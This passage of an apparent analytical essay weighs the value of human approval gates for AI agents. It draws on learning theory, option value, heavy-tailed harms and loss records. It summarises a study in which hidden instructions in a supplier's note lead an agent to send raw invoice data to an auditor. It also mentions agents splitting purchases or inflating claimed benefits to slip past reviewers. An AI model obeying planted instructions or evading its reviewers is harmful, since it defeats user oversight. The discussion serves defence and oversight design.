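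The agent aims to shrink two quantities to zero as the number of steps grows. The first is its *regret*, which is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The second is the share of steps at which it asks for help, so that it eventually needs very little supervision.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that this is impossible in general. For any agent that asks questions ever more rarely, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause one. The proof divides possible situations into many small regions, where knowing what is safe in one region doesn't help the agent tell what is safe in another.

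For example, suppose an agent makes a million decisions about situations spread evenly along a line with 10,000 regions. In each region, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and a coin toss decided which is which. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 regions and has to guess in the others. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though no single choice carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. The theorem is about the worst environment that fits the assumptions, though, and ordinary environments may be far less dangerous.

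The positive result needs the following assumptions:

- If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the difference in payoff between the mentor's action for the present situation and the mentor's action for another one is at most a constant L times the distance between the two. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies that an ordinary algorithm could learn if no mistake were fatal. Technically the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or else a finite VC dimension and situations that aren't too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how hard a family is to learn.
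- The agent can tell how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

Under these conditions, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking both fall to zero. To keep mistakes few, it gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weights of policies that would have chosen differently. To keep the harm from each mistake small, it checks before following a policy whether the mentor took the same action in a similar past situation, and asks the mentor if not.

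The guarantee is weak in practice because the agent's rate of asking for help falls extremely slowly when situations have many features. Leaving aside logarithmic terms, halving the guaranteed rate takes 64 times as many decisions if one number describes each situation, and about 4 trillion times as many if ten numbers do. A software agent's situations surely need more than ten. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor learns to be about as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

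Their first paper concerned only avoiding catastrophe, and an agent that does nothing useful can be very safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also requires the agent to earn a high reward. They illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which, so trying either action risks permanent low reward, and ignoring either risks missing the high reward.

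Much earlier research avoided this problem by assuming that the agent could recover from any error or by resetting it regularly. Some of it compared the agent only with the best choices available in the states it had reached. An agent in Hell meets that standard perfectly, since no action there is better than another. The 2025 paper compares the agent with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, it proves that the average shortfall in reward and the rate of asking both go to zero, even with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many possible states. It also improves the guarantee for avoiding catastrophe. With ten-number descriptions, halving the rate of asking now takes about 4 million times as many decisions, down from 4 trillion.

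In both papers the mentor demonstrates an action rather than vetoing one. If there are only two possible actions and one is safe, this difference disappears, because refusing the wrong action reveals the right one. But a programming agent may have thousands of commands to choose from, and a refusal rules out only one, so it gives the agent much less to apply to similar situations than a demonstration would. The mentor also helps when the agent asks, whereas an approval gate stops the agent whether or not it recognizes the danger. The theorems give good grounds for concentrating supervision on unfamiliar situations, and they suggest that a reviewer who rejects a proposal should also say what to do instead. They don't prove that vetoes alone would be enough.

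### When average behaviour is enough

Many of an agent's decisions don't need this kind of protection. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In such a situation, the mistakes a system makes when its circumstances change are tolerable, because retraining will correct it before they add up to much.

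His formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming that the system behaves well at every later step. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the total value of T decisions to fall short of what a well-aligned system would achieve by no more than a constant multiple of

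ρ·k·√T

Dividing by T gives a shortfall per decision of about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

Suppose that a decision can cost at most $100, that developers can retrain after every 10 decisions, and that the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the shortfall is at most $1 per decision, so it would hardly make sense to spend $1 reviewing each one. If a single decision can cost $10 million, the limit rises to $100,000 per decision, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Good average behaviour is then no longer enough, and stopping individual decisions starts to matter.

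Because ρ assumes good behaviour afterwards, it measures the harm that remains after repairs. Deleting a database that has a good backup looks alarming, but ρ is small because the only loss is the effort of restoring it. Deleting the only copy has a large ρ. ρ therefore puts reversibility and size on the same scale, much as Anthropic's severity scores do. A low ρ doesn't rule out all danger. Christiano himself describes how many small harms could add up to a disaster that nobody understands.

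### When the rejection is the irreversible step

A reviewer can also do permanent damage by rejecting an action. If a pharmacist refuses an unusual but correct dose, the infection may become untreatable before anyone reconsiders. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) writes that the idea of irreversibility is poorly defined because time runs in one direction, so any loss is in some sense irreversible. For example, the company cannot recover the hosting fees it pays while it waits to delete its database.

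This is a sound objection to any rule that favours rejection whenever approval has irreversible effects, but not to the calculation, which compares the options each choice leaves open and the losses each causes. In the database example, waiting was ahead by 2, so if refusing also caused a permanent loss of more than 2, the reviewer should approve. Waiting can also lose its advantage if the opportunity might disappear during the month. If the chance of that is w, waiting is worth 9·(1 − w), which is less than 7 once w exceeds about 22%. When the reviewer isn't sure of learning much by waiting, even a modest chance of losing the opportunity can cancel the advantage.

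*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, argues that reversibility and the option value of waiting are both matters of degree. It adds that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing a key window. Waiting can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more beneficial.

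Climate policy can cause irreversible losses whether a government acts now or waits. If it spends heavily on cutting emissions and warming turns out to be mild, it may never recover the money, but if it waits for better science, it allows warming that it can't reverse. The OECD says that a decision tree can include both losses. Counting only one would make the policy that avoids it look like the cautious choice.

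The general economic case for caution is also weaker than the simple example suggests. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept that keeping options open is worth more when the future is more uncertain. But they conclude that this gives the precautionary principle only a weak economic basis, because uncertainty has other effects, such as making people want to save more for the future. A company that expects trouble might reasonably take the sure 10 now to build up a reserve. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the bias towards flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognized, but it fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. The 2 points in the database example depend on a dollar being worth the same whenever it arrives, which is a reasonable approximation for a large company's routine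 decisions but a poor one for a firm that can't pay next week's wages.

Mistaken rejections can also be hard to notice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a passage quoted on Astral Codex Ten, argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were preventing disasters, but were forcing the world to rely on fossil fuels and helping to cause the climate crisis. The blog's author agrees and sees the same pattern in ethics reviews that delay medical research. These are broad historical judgements, and how much of today's emissions any campaign caused would be hard to establish. Still, a reviewer sees the accidents that follow approvals and rarely hears about the benefits that a refusal prevented. The value equation counts the loss of those benefits under false rejections, and if the opportunity doesn't return, G has to include all the benefits the proposal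 would eventually have brought.

A reviewer can reduce the problem by giving a reason with each rejection and setting a date to reconsider it. When a delay might be fatal, it may be sensible to approve by default.

### Making actions undoable

Rejection is only one way to avoid an irreversible loss. In the database example, being able to undo the deletion for free was worth 19, compared with 9 for waiting, because the company gets the immediate benefit and still avoids the disaster. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 for a backup before approving the deletion. If it pays only when it has to restore the data, which happens one time in ten, it could spend up to 100 on the restoration and still do at least as well as by waiting.

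Approval can be better than waiting even if the undo is unreliable. Suppose the company notices the problem in time to restore the data with probability d. Approval is then worth 7 + 12d. Waiting is worth 9 if the month's investigation always finds the truth, and less otherwise. So even against a perfect investigation, approval is better when d is above 1/6, for example when the undo works one time in five.

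A second advantage of being able to undo an action is that taking it provides the missing information. If the company moves the database to an archive instead of deleting it, any program that still needs the data will fail, and somebody will complain. A reviewer who keeps the database running and asks around may learn nothing.

Software teams can reduce the harm of a bad approval by taking a snapshot before a change, testing on a copy, or holding outgoing messages for a few minutes. Each of these also reduces the value of rejecting the action. A company that adds good backups should expect human review to become less valuable, which is a good outcome because mistakes do less harm.

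Backups and undo cannot always replace human review. A backup does not help if the agent can delete it too, or if the harm becomes visible only after the backup has expired. Some actions, such as leaking source code to a competitor, cannot be undone at all. The amount of work left for reviewers depends on the share of an agent's actions that cannot be reversed.

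## Theory: objections to the expected-value argument

The value equation and the database example both multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This method can fail when harm has no upper limit or when probabilities are tiny. Even where it works, a reviewer can misapply it by counting rare harms but not rare gains, or by watching for one terrible proposal when the damage comes from thousands of ordinary ones.

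### Harm without a limit

If harms follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or less, the mean harm is infinite. The value equation then gives an infinite value to any reviewer who catches some fixed share of harms of every size. The obvious remedy is to cap the harm at an amount H, such as everything the company owns. At α = 1, the chance that a harm exceeds x is m/x, where m is the smallest harm. The area under that curve is m between 0 and m, and m·ln(H/m) between m and H, so

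mean = m(1 + ln(H/m))

Every tenfold increase in the cap adds about 2.3 times the smallest harm, and the mean never settles. With a smallest harm of $1,000, the mean harm depends on the cap and the tail index as follows:

| Largest possible harm | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.16 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $15,900 | $7,910 | $5,180 | $2,940 |
| $1 billion | $75,200 | $14,800 | $6,560 | $3,000 |
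| $1 trillion | $311,000 | $21,700 | $7,020 | $3,000 |

Raising the cap on losses from $1 million to $1 billion hardly changes the expected loss at α = 1.5, but nearly doubles it at α = 1 and multiplies it by almost five at α = 0.8. In the last two cases, we can't know the expected loss without knowing the cap.

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this problem can arise even when the underlying risk looks light-tailed, a result he calls the *dismal theorem*. Suppose that the growth rate of people's consumption follows a bell curve whose width has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. A forecast that allows for this uncertainty has to average over all the possible widths, which produces a Student-t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. Meanwhile, an extra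 dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value grows exponentially as the growth rate gets worse. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power-law decline, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

For example, suppose that disaster comes in steps, each of which halves consumption and makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. Suppose also that the probability of k steps falls very quickly, as 1/k¹⁰. Multiplying this probability by the value of the extra dollar gives about 0.0001 for 10 steps, 0.1 for 20 steps and 13 trillion for 50 steps. After the seventh step, each further step adds more to the expected value than the one before.

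By the fiftieth step, people consume less than a quadrillionth of what they consume now, which is hard to take literally. Weitzman therefore sets a floor under consumption, which he derives from what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1% of current consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times as much, the floor is 0.1%. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for the survival of a civilization, and the expected value of the extra dollar grows without limit as that figure grows. The floor makes the expected value finite, but that doesn't help much if nobody can justify where the floor is set.

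William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem rests on unusual assumptions, including a utility function under which zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also shows that a heavy tail isn't enough by itself to make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. In his simplified version, people's coefficient of risk aversion must also be at least 1 plus the tail index of the disasters.

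To estimate that index, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He put it at about 4.2 for disasters in general and about 2.4 for the very worst, although the second figure is based on few cases. With an index of 3, the coefficient of risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. But past wars and depressions may be a poor guide to an unprecedented disaster, which was Weitzman's main worry. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

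Weitzman agrees that the problem goes away if we have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited, as when a risk affects only a small part of someone's assets. This matters for review because most agents are in that position. Spending caps and restricted permissions limit what they can lose.

Nordhaus's earthquake-planning example suggests how to check whether the limit matters. Planners might first choose a safe distance from a fault by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They can stop once the recommended distance stabilizes, but if it keeps growing, no best distance exists.

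A company can do the same with the cap on harm. The reviewer in the first worked example catches half of the harmful proposals, refuses 2% of the others and costs $1 per review. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, and harms have α = 1 and a minimum of $1,000, review pays for itself once the cap is above about $148,000. It is worth 96 cents per proposal with a cap of $1 million and $4.41 with a cap of $1 billion. A company that assumes a cap of $1 million when the true cap is $1 billion will therefore underestimate the value of review but still be right to use it.

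This reassurance doesn't extend to agents that control power grids or laboratories, where nobody can state a cap on the harm with confidence. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among a few possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, although he found climate change more worrying. For such systems, the value equation can show that careful review is worth a lot, but the exact figure is unreliable, and deciding whether to run the system at all matters more.

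Nordhaus also notes that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing can be done about the worst asteroids, their damage does not affect how much to spend on deflecting the others. Similarly, a harm that would get past the approval gate adds nothing to the reviewer's value, however large it is.

### Tiny probabilities

A finite but enormous harm can also give strange results. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

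Philosophers call the view that leads to this result *fanaticism*. It holds that for any sure benefit and any tiny probability, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure benefit. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. He argues that if we reject it, our ranking of two options can depend on our beliefs about remote events that neither option affects.

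In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles has an unattractive consequence. Suppose someone can repeatedly swap a prize for one ten times as large, each time keeping 99.9% of the previous chance of winning. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 20,000 of them a sure thing has become about a 1 in 490 million chance of an unimaginably large prize. We can accept every swap, which is reckless. We can refuse one of them, which passes up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Or we can say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which gives up the transitivity of "better than".

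Ordinary review cases don't depend on how this paradox is resolved. If one proposal in a thousand is harmful, one of the worst 1% of harms occurs about once in 100,000 proposals. A company that reviews 100,000 proposals a year has a 63% chance of facing at least one that year and is practically certain to face one within ten years. Someone who ignores risks below, say, 1 in a billion would still prepare for this one.

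Applying a cutoff to each proposal separately is the more tempting mistake. A reviewer who treats any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero would approve all 100,000 of those proposals and so accept a 63% chance of disaster. Weitzman likewise objects to setting small, imprecise probabilities to zero. A cutoff makes more sense when applied to the combined risk of all the proposals a policy covers.

The puzzles do become relevant when someone claims that a routine action might destroy civilization. Suppose the loss would be $100 trillion and a harmless proposal is worth $100. Under the rule from the value equation, the reviewer should refuse whenever the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 in a trillion. No reviewer can tell 1 in a trillion from 1 in a quadrillion, so a reviewer who followed the rule would end up refusing any proposal that someone had told a frightening enough story about. An agent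 could exploit the same weakness to win approval by claiming that its proposal has a tiny chance of ending all disease.

The best reply is that a rejection has value only if the reviewer has evidence that separates this proposal from the others. Nearly any action, including a refusal, could lead to disaster, so that possibility alone gives no reason to stop one proposal instead of another. If a class of actions seems to carry an unacceptable risk, the owner can forbid it in advance, and the reviewer doesn't have to estimate probabilities on the order of one in a trillion.

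### Gains can be heavy-tailed too

A reviewer who refuses everything unusual may stop the worst proposals but also the best ones. The value equation subtracts the benefit lost to false rejections, but it uses the average benefit G, so it understates the loss if the reviewer is more likely to refuse very good proposals than mediocre ones.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are unusual. One unusual proposal would do $1,000,000 of harm, another would bring in $1,000,000, and each of the other 9,998 proposals is worth $100. The reviewer refuses all 100 unusual proposals and approves the rest. That prevents $1,000,000 of harm, but it loses the $1,000,000 gain and the $9,800 that the other 98 were worth. Reviewing all 10,000 proposals at $1 each costs another $10,000, so the company ends up $19,800 worse off than if it had approved everything without review.

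The reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of just under 1%, but those false rejections block about half of the benefit that the proposals offered. A company should therefore weight false rejections by the benefit lost, just as it should weight the catch rate by severity.

The possibility of a large gain also raises the risk a reviewer should accept. When a harmless proposal was worth $100 and a harmful one would cost $1,000,000, refusal was better if the chance of harm exceeded 1 in 10,000. In the present example, harmless unusual proposals are worth $10,200 on average, so the threshold is about 1 in 100. A reviewer who kept the old threshold would refuse unusual proposals at about a hundredth of the risk that justifies refusal.

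How common such gains are depends on the kind of work. Internet companies measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random sample of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who see the old one. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) models a company that has many ideas of unknown quality and a limited number of users to test them on. Testing an idea on n users estimates its quality with a random error whose variance is inversely proportional to n. The company then chooses which ideas to adopt, aiming to maximise their total quality.

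The best way to divide up the users depends on how heavy the tail of the ideas' quality is. If great ideas are only moderately better than ordinary ones, the company should run a few large tests, because it learns almost nothing from a tiny test with a noisy result. If a few ideas are enormously better than the others, the company should run many small tests, because those few ideas account for most of the value and even a tiny test will reveal them. The first case holds when the third moment of the distribution, the mean of the quality cubed, is finite. For a power-law tail, that means a tail index above 3.

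Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail index between 1 and 2 from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which means the tail is very heavy. They conclude that Bing's tests, which averaged about 20 million users, were larger than necessary, and that testing more ideas on fewer users each would increase profits almost in proportion to the number of ideas. They suggest Bing could run 20% more tests just by no longer screening out ideas beforehand. These figures come from a preliminary draft, but they are direct evidence that a veto on untested ideas can lose more value than it protects.

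Bing can be permissive about which ideas it tests because a bad idea does little harm. A test typically lasts a week and affects only some users, and the company can switch the change off afterwards. This caps the loss and preserves the chance of a large gain. When a programming agent wants to rewrite a database in an unfamiliar way, the reviewer can often limit the harm similarly by letting it run the change on a copy. A small test can't limit the harm from an action that does its damage on the first attempt, such as publishing a secret.

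The other reply is that the reviewer can learn to distinguish good unusual proposals from bad ones. Suppose the reviewer in the example spends an extra $50 on each of the 100 unusual proposals and then refuses the harmful one with 70% probability and each of the others with 10% probability. The expected value of review rises from −$19,800 to about +$584,000. The case for rare rejections therefore holds only if the reviewer investigates. Rejecting a good proposal temporarily also does less harm than rejecting it permanently, unless the delay itself does serious damage, as when a regulator holds up an effective medicine.

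### Harm spread over many approvals

Rejections matter less if no single proposal does much harm. Suppose an agent buys cloud storage 10,000 times in a year and overspends by $100 each time, so the company loses $1,000,000. An engineer would have to spend $150 worth of time to find out that a particular purchase is too large. That is more than the check would save, so a reviewer who considers the proposals one at a time will approve them all. Checking every purchase would cost $1,500,000, which is more than the waste.

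Under the catastrophe principle, a very large total almost always comes from one very large harm. The principle doesn't apply here because it assumes that individual harms are heavy-tailed. Every harm in this example is $100, so a large total can only come from many harms. The principle also describes totals far above the expected total, and the $1,000,000 total here is the expected one. Finally, the principle assumes that harms are independent, which these aren't if they share a cause, such as a default setting that is too generous.

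That shared cause also makes the problem easy to fix. An engineer who checks ten purchases at random, for $1,500, will see the pattern and can change the setting. Even if only 1% of a million purchases were excessive, a random check of 300 would find at least one with 95% probability. The same check would have only a 0.03% chance of including the one catastrophic proposal in a million. Sampling therefore works better than rejecting individual proposals when harm is spread over many approvals, and worse when harm is concentrated. A company can also concentrate the spread-out harm in one decision by asking the reviewer to decide on the rule "buy storage in this size by default". Rejecting that rule is worth up to $1,000,000.

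This remedy assumes that a reviewer who looks closely at a purchase can see what is wrong with it. Christiano, whose low-stakes condition covers systems whose individual decisions matter little, describes a case where this assumption fails. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. He warns that the world could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand any of them. Random sampling wouldn't help, because the reviewer would approve each piece even after studying it.

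Harms may also do more damage together than the sum of their individual effects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, distinguishes *decisive* existential risks, in which an AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock. The value equation assigns each proposal its own harm, but in the accumulative case no such number exists, because the harm from one disruption depends on how many others there have been. If people know what to count, an owner could limit the total, for example by capping the number of accounts that agents may control, and require a fresh decision when the total nears the limit.

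Sometimes, however, many harmless steps lead up to one harmful step, and a single rejection can still stop it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The user can tell that the request breaks the original instruction only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

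In this case the harm is concentrated in the last step, and refusing that step prevents it. Detection is difficult because the approval prompt doesn't show the evidence the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious. Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them, with a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

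| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The advantage of the fourth screen over the third is uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a sequence of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Half of the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had good reason to be alert. Reviewers who see one harmful request in a thousand may do much worse.

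Hossain and colleagues also built a program that tracks where each file's contents came from and automatically blocks suspicious actions. With the program running, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 5% of malicious runs, down from 43%, and completed 83% of harmless tasks, down from 87%. When they removed the program's memory of earlier steps, it detected 20% of multi-step violations, down from 86%. To stop this kind of harm, a human reviewer also needs a record of how the agent reached the current request, and more prompts cannot replace that record.

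### Vetoes that nobody has to use

The power to reject can also be valuable when the reviewer never uses it, because people may not propose what they know the reviewer will refuse. Suppose an employee wants to spend $100,000 on new servers, while the reviewer thinks $30,000 is ideal and considers overspending as bad as underspending by the same amount. The company currently spends nothing, and the employee has one chance to ask. The reviewer would approve any request under $60,000 rather than leave spending at zero. An employee who knows this asks for just under $60,000 and gets it. The approval rate is 100%, but the reviewer's power to reject has cut spending by about $40,000.

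Political scientists use models of this kind to study presidents and legislatures. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), Charles Cameron analyses how the US Congress anticipates the president's response when it writes bills. A president who vetoes few bills may therefore still have a great deal of influence over the content of legislation.

The value equation includes only the harm that rejections stop, so it understates the value of a reviewer whose judgement proposers anticipate. But in that case, most of the value doesn't come from the rejections themselves. A few rejections may still be necessary, since an employee who learns that the reviewer approves everything will go back to asking for $100,000.

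It is less clear that AI agents behave like the employee. An agent can take a reviewer's preferences into account only if it has information about them, for instance from its instructions, its training or a memory of earlier refusals. An agent with that information may also learn to get around the reviewer, say by splitting one large purchase into several that look too small to question. The company could test for anticipation by comparing what the agent proposes when a person must approve its actions with what it does when they run automatically. If the two are the same, anticipated vetoes add nothing to the value of review.

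### Could preventing small failures make things worse?

A more radical objection is that a reviewer can do harm by succeeding. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that safety measures for AI may work in the same way, based on four premises:

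- A serious failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect things to go.
- Safety measures increase how powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Review could fit this pattern if people give an agent more power because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a company lets an agent spend $1,000 a month and raises the limit by 5% after each month without a failure. When the agent fails, the company loses that month's whole limit and resets it to $1,000. Without a reviewer, the chance of failure is 20% a month. The first failure comes after five months on average and costs an average of $1,250, so the company loses about $250 a month. If a reviewer stops three quarters of the failures, the chance falls to 5% a month and the first failure comes after 20 months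 on average. The limit may be very high by then, so the average failure costs $20,000, and the company loses about $1,000 a month, four times as much as without the reviewer.

The company can avoid this by capping the limit. With a cap of $5,000, the reviewer halves the monthly loss, from about $250 to about $125. So a good record under review isn't enough to justify giving an agent more power. The company also needs to know what would happen if the reviewer missed something.

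Cappelen and colleagues consider similar replies and doubt that they work for very powerful AI. *Optimism* holds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They respond that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and that even a brief lapse would be disastrous once a system is powerful enough. A human reviewer is clearly fallible in this way. *Mitigation* would limit the damage from a failure, as a spending cap does. They accept that ordinary mitigation can be useful, but they expect it to fail against an extreme disaster because of the same weaknesses.

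*Holism* holds that we shouldn't focus on the size of the first failure. They illustrate it with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They agree about the village but doubt that AI is similar, because we can't be sure that an AI catastrophe will happen whatever we do, and preventing accidents might bring it forward by attracting more investment.

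The argument is much weaker against reviewing everyday agents. Cappelen and colleagues exclude measures such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which don't obviously make the risk grow. They also define a "failure" as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a customer database prevents a real loss, and it would be strange to allow the deletion as a warning. A rejection also leaves a record of what the agent tried to do, so a company that investigates it before expanding the agent's powers can learn from the attempt without losing the data.

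## Loss records: how concentrated harms are in fact

Under a Pareto distribution, the worst 1% of harms cause at least half of the total only if the tail index is about 1.18 or lower. Researchers have estimated the index for nuclear accidents, data breaches, bank losses and several other kinds of harm, but the records for AI systems are much poorer.

### Estimating a tail index

A Pareto distribution usually describes only large losses, so an analyst has to choose a threshold and ignore the losses below it. The classic method, the *Hill estimator*, divides each of the k largest losses by the smallest of them and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The estimated index is 1 divided by that average. If a company's five largest losses are $1,000,000, $400,000, $200,000, $150,000 and $100,000, the ratios are 10, 4, 2, 1.5 and 1, their logarithms average 0.96, and the estimated index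 is 1.04. Some versions divide the sum of the logarithms by k − 1 instead of k, which gives 0.84. The mean is finite only if the index is above 1, so with this few losses, a minor choice of formula decides whether the estimated mean is finite.

Estimates of α become more precise only slowly as losses are added, because the standard error is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of large losses used. An estimate of 1.16 from 100 large losses has a 95% interval from about 0.93 to 1.39. At the lower end the mean is infinite, and at the upper end the worst 1% of harms cause only a little over a quarter of the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that k should be 1% to 5% of the record, so 100 large losses require a record of 2,000 to 10,000.

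Analysts choose the threshold by plotting the estimate for many values of k and looking for a stretch where it stays steady. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada, the estimate settles at about 0.85 near the top 5% of fires. In a similar plot for AT&T's stock, the estimate never settles, so the method gives no usable answer.

### Nuclear accidents

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014. Each accident killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and its cost includes $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for about 60% of the total cost, more than the other 173 accidents combined.

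For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, the estimated index is between 0.5 and 0.6, and it stays in that range when the cost threshold is raised to as much as $1 billion. For an estimate of 0.55, the standard error formula gives an interval of about 0.41 to 0.69.

The 44 accidents of that size before 1980 had a higher median cost ($283 million, against $77 million later), but their tail was exponential. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median. A tail index therefore describes an industry during a particular period, and new safety measures can change it.

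The largest accidents may be even worse than the index implies. The four largest radiation releases are well above what a Pareto distribution fitted to the smaller ones predicts, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable past a certain point. Sornette and his colleagues call such outliers "dragon kings". According to *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a single event that accounts for 60% of the total corresponds to an index of 0.4 under a pure Pareto distribution. The evidence for outliers is weaker in the damage figures, with p-values around 0.1.

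### Data breaches

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) covers 956 thefts and leaks of personal information, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008, with the size of each measured by the number of people whose data was exposed. For breaches affecting more than about 70,000 people, the tail index is 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest breach, at the retailer TJX, exposed the data of more than 90 million people, almost as many as the next three breaches combined.

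The index was stable over time and similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. Much of the variation came from the size of the organisation. Among organisations with ten times as many employees, the largest breaches were about 20 times as large. Maillart and Sornette infer that, once intruders are inside an organisation, stealing many records takes them little more effort than stealing a few. Similarly, an agent with a database password can delete one row or every row with a single command.

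The cost of a breach may not be proportional to the number of people affected, but Chen and Wang cite two later studies of cyber losses, by Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), with tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7.

### Bank losses

Banks' *operational losses* come from fraud, mistakes and failed systems, so they are closer to an agent's errors than nuclear accidents are. *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004) analyses more than 47,000 such losses from 89 banks. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, had collected them across eight lines of business. The paper compares conventional insurance models with one that fits only the losses above a high threshold, and the threshold model described the largest losses well.

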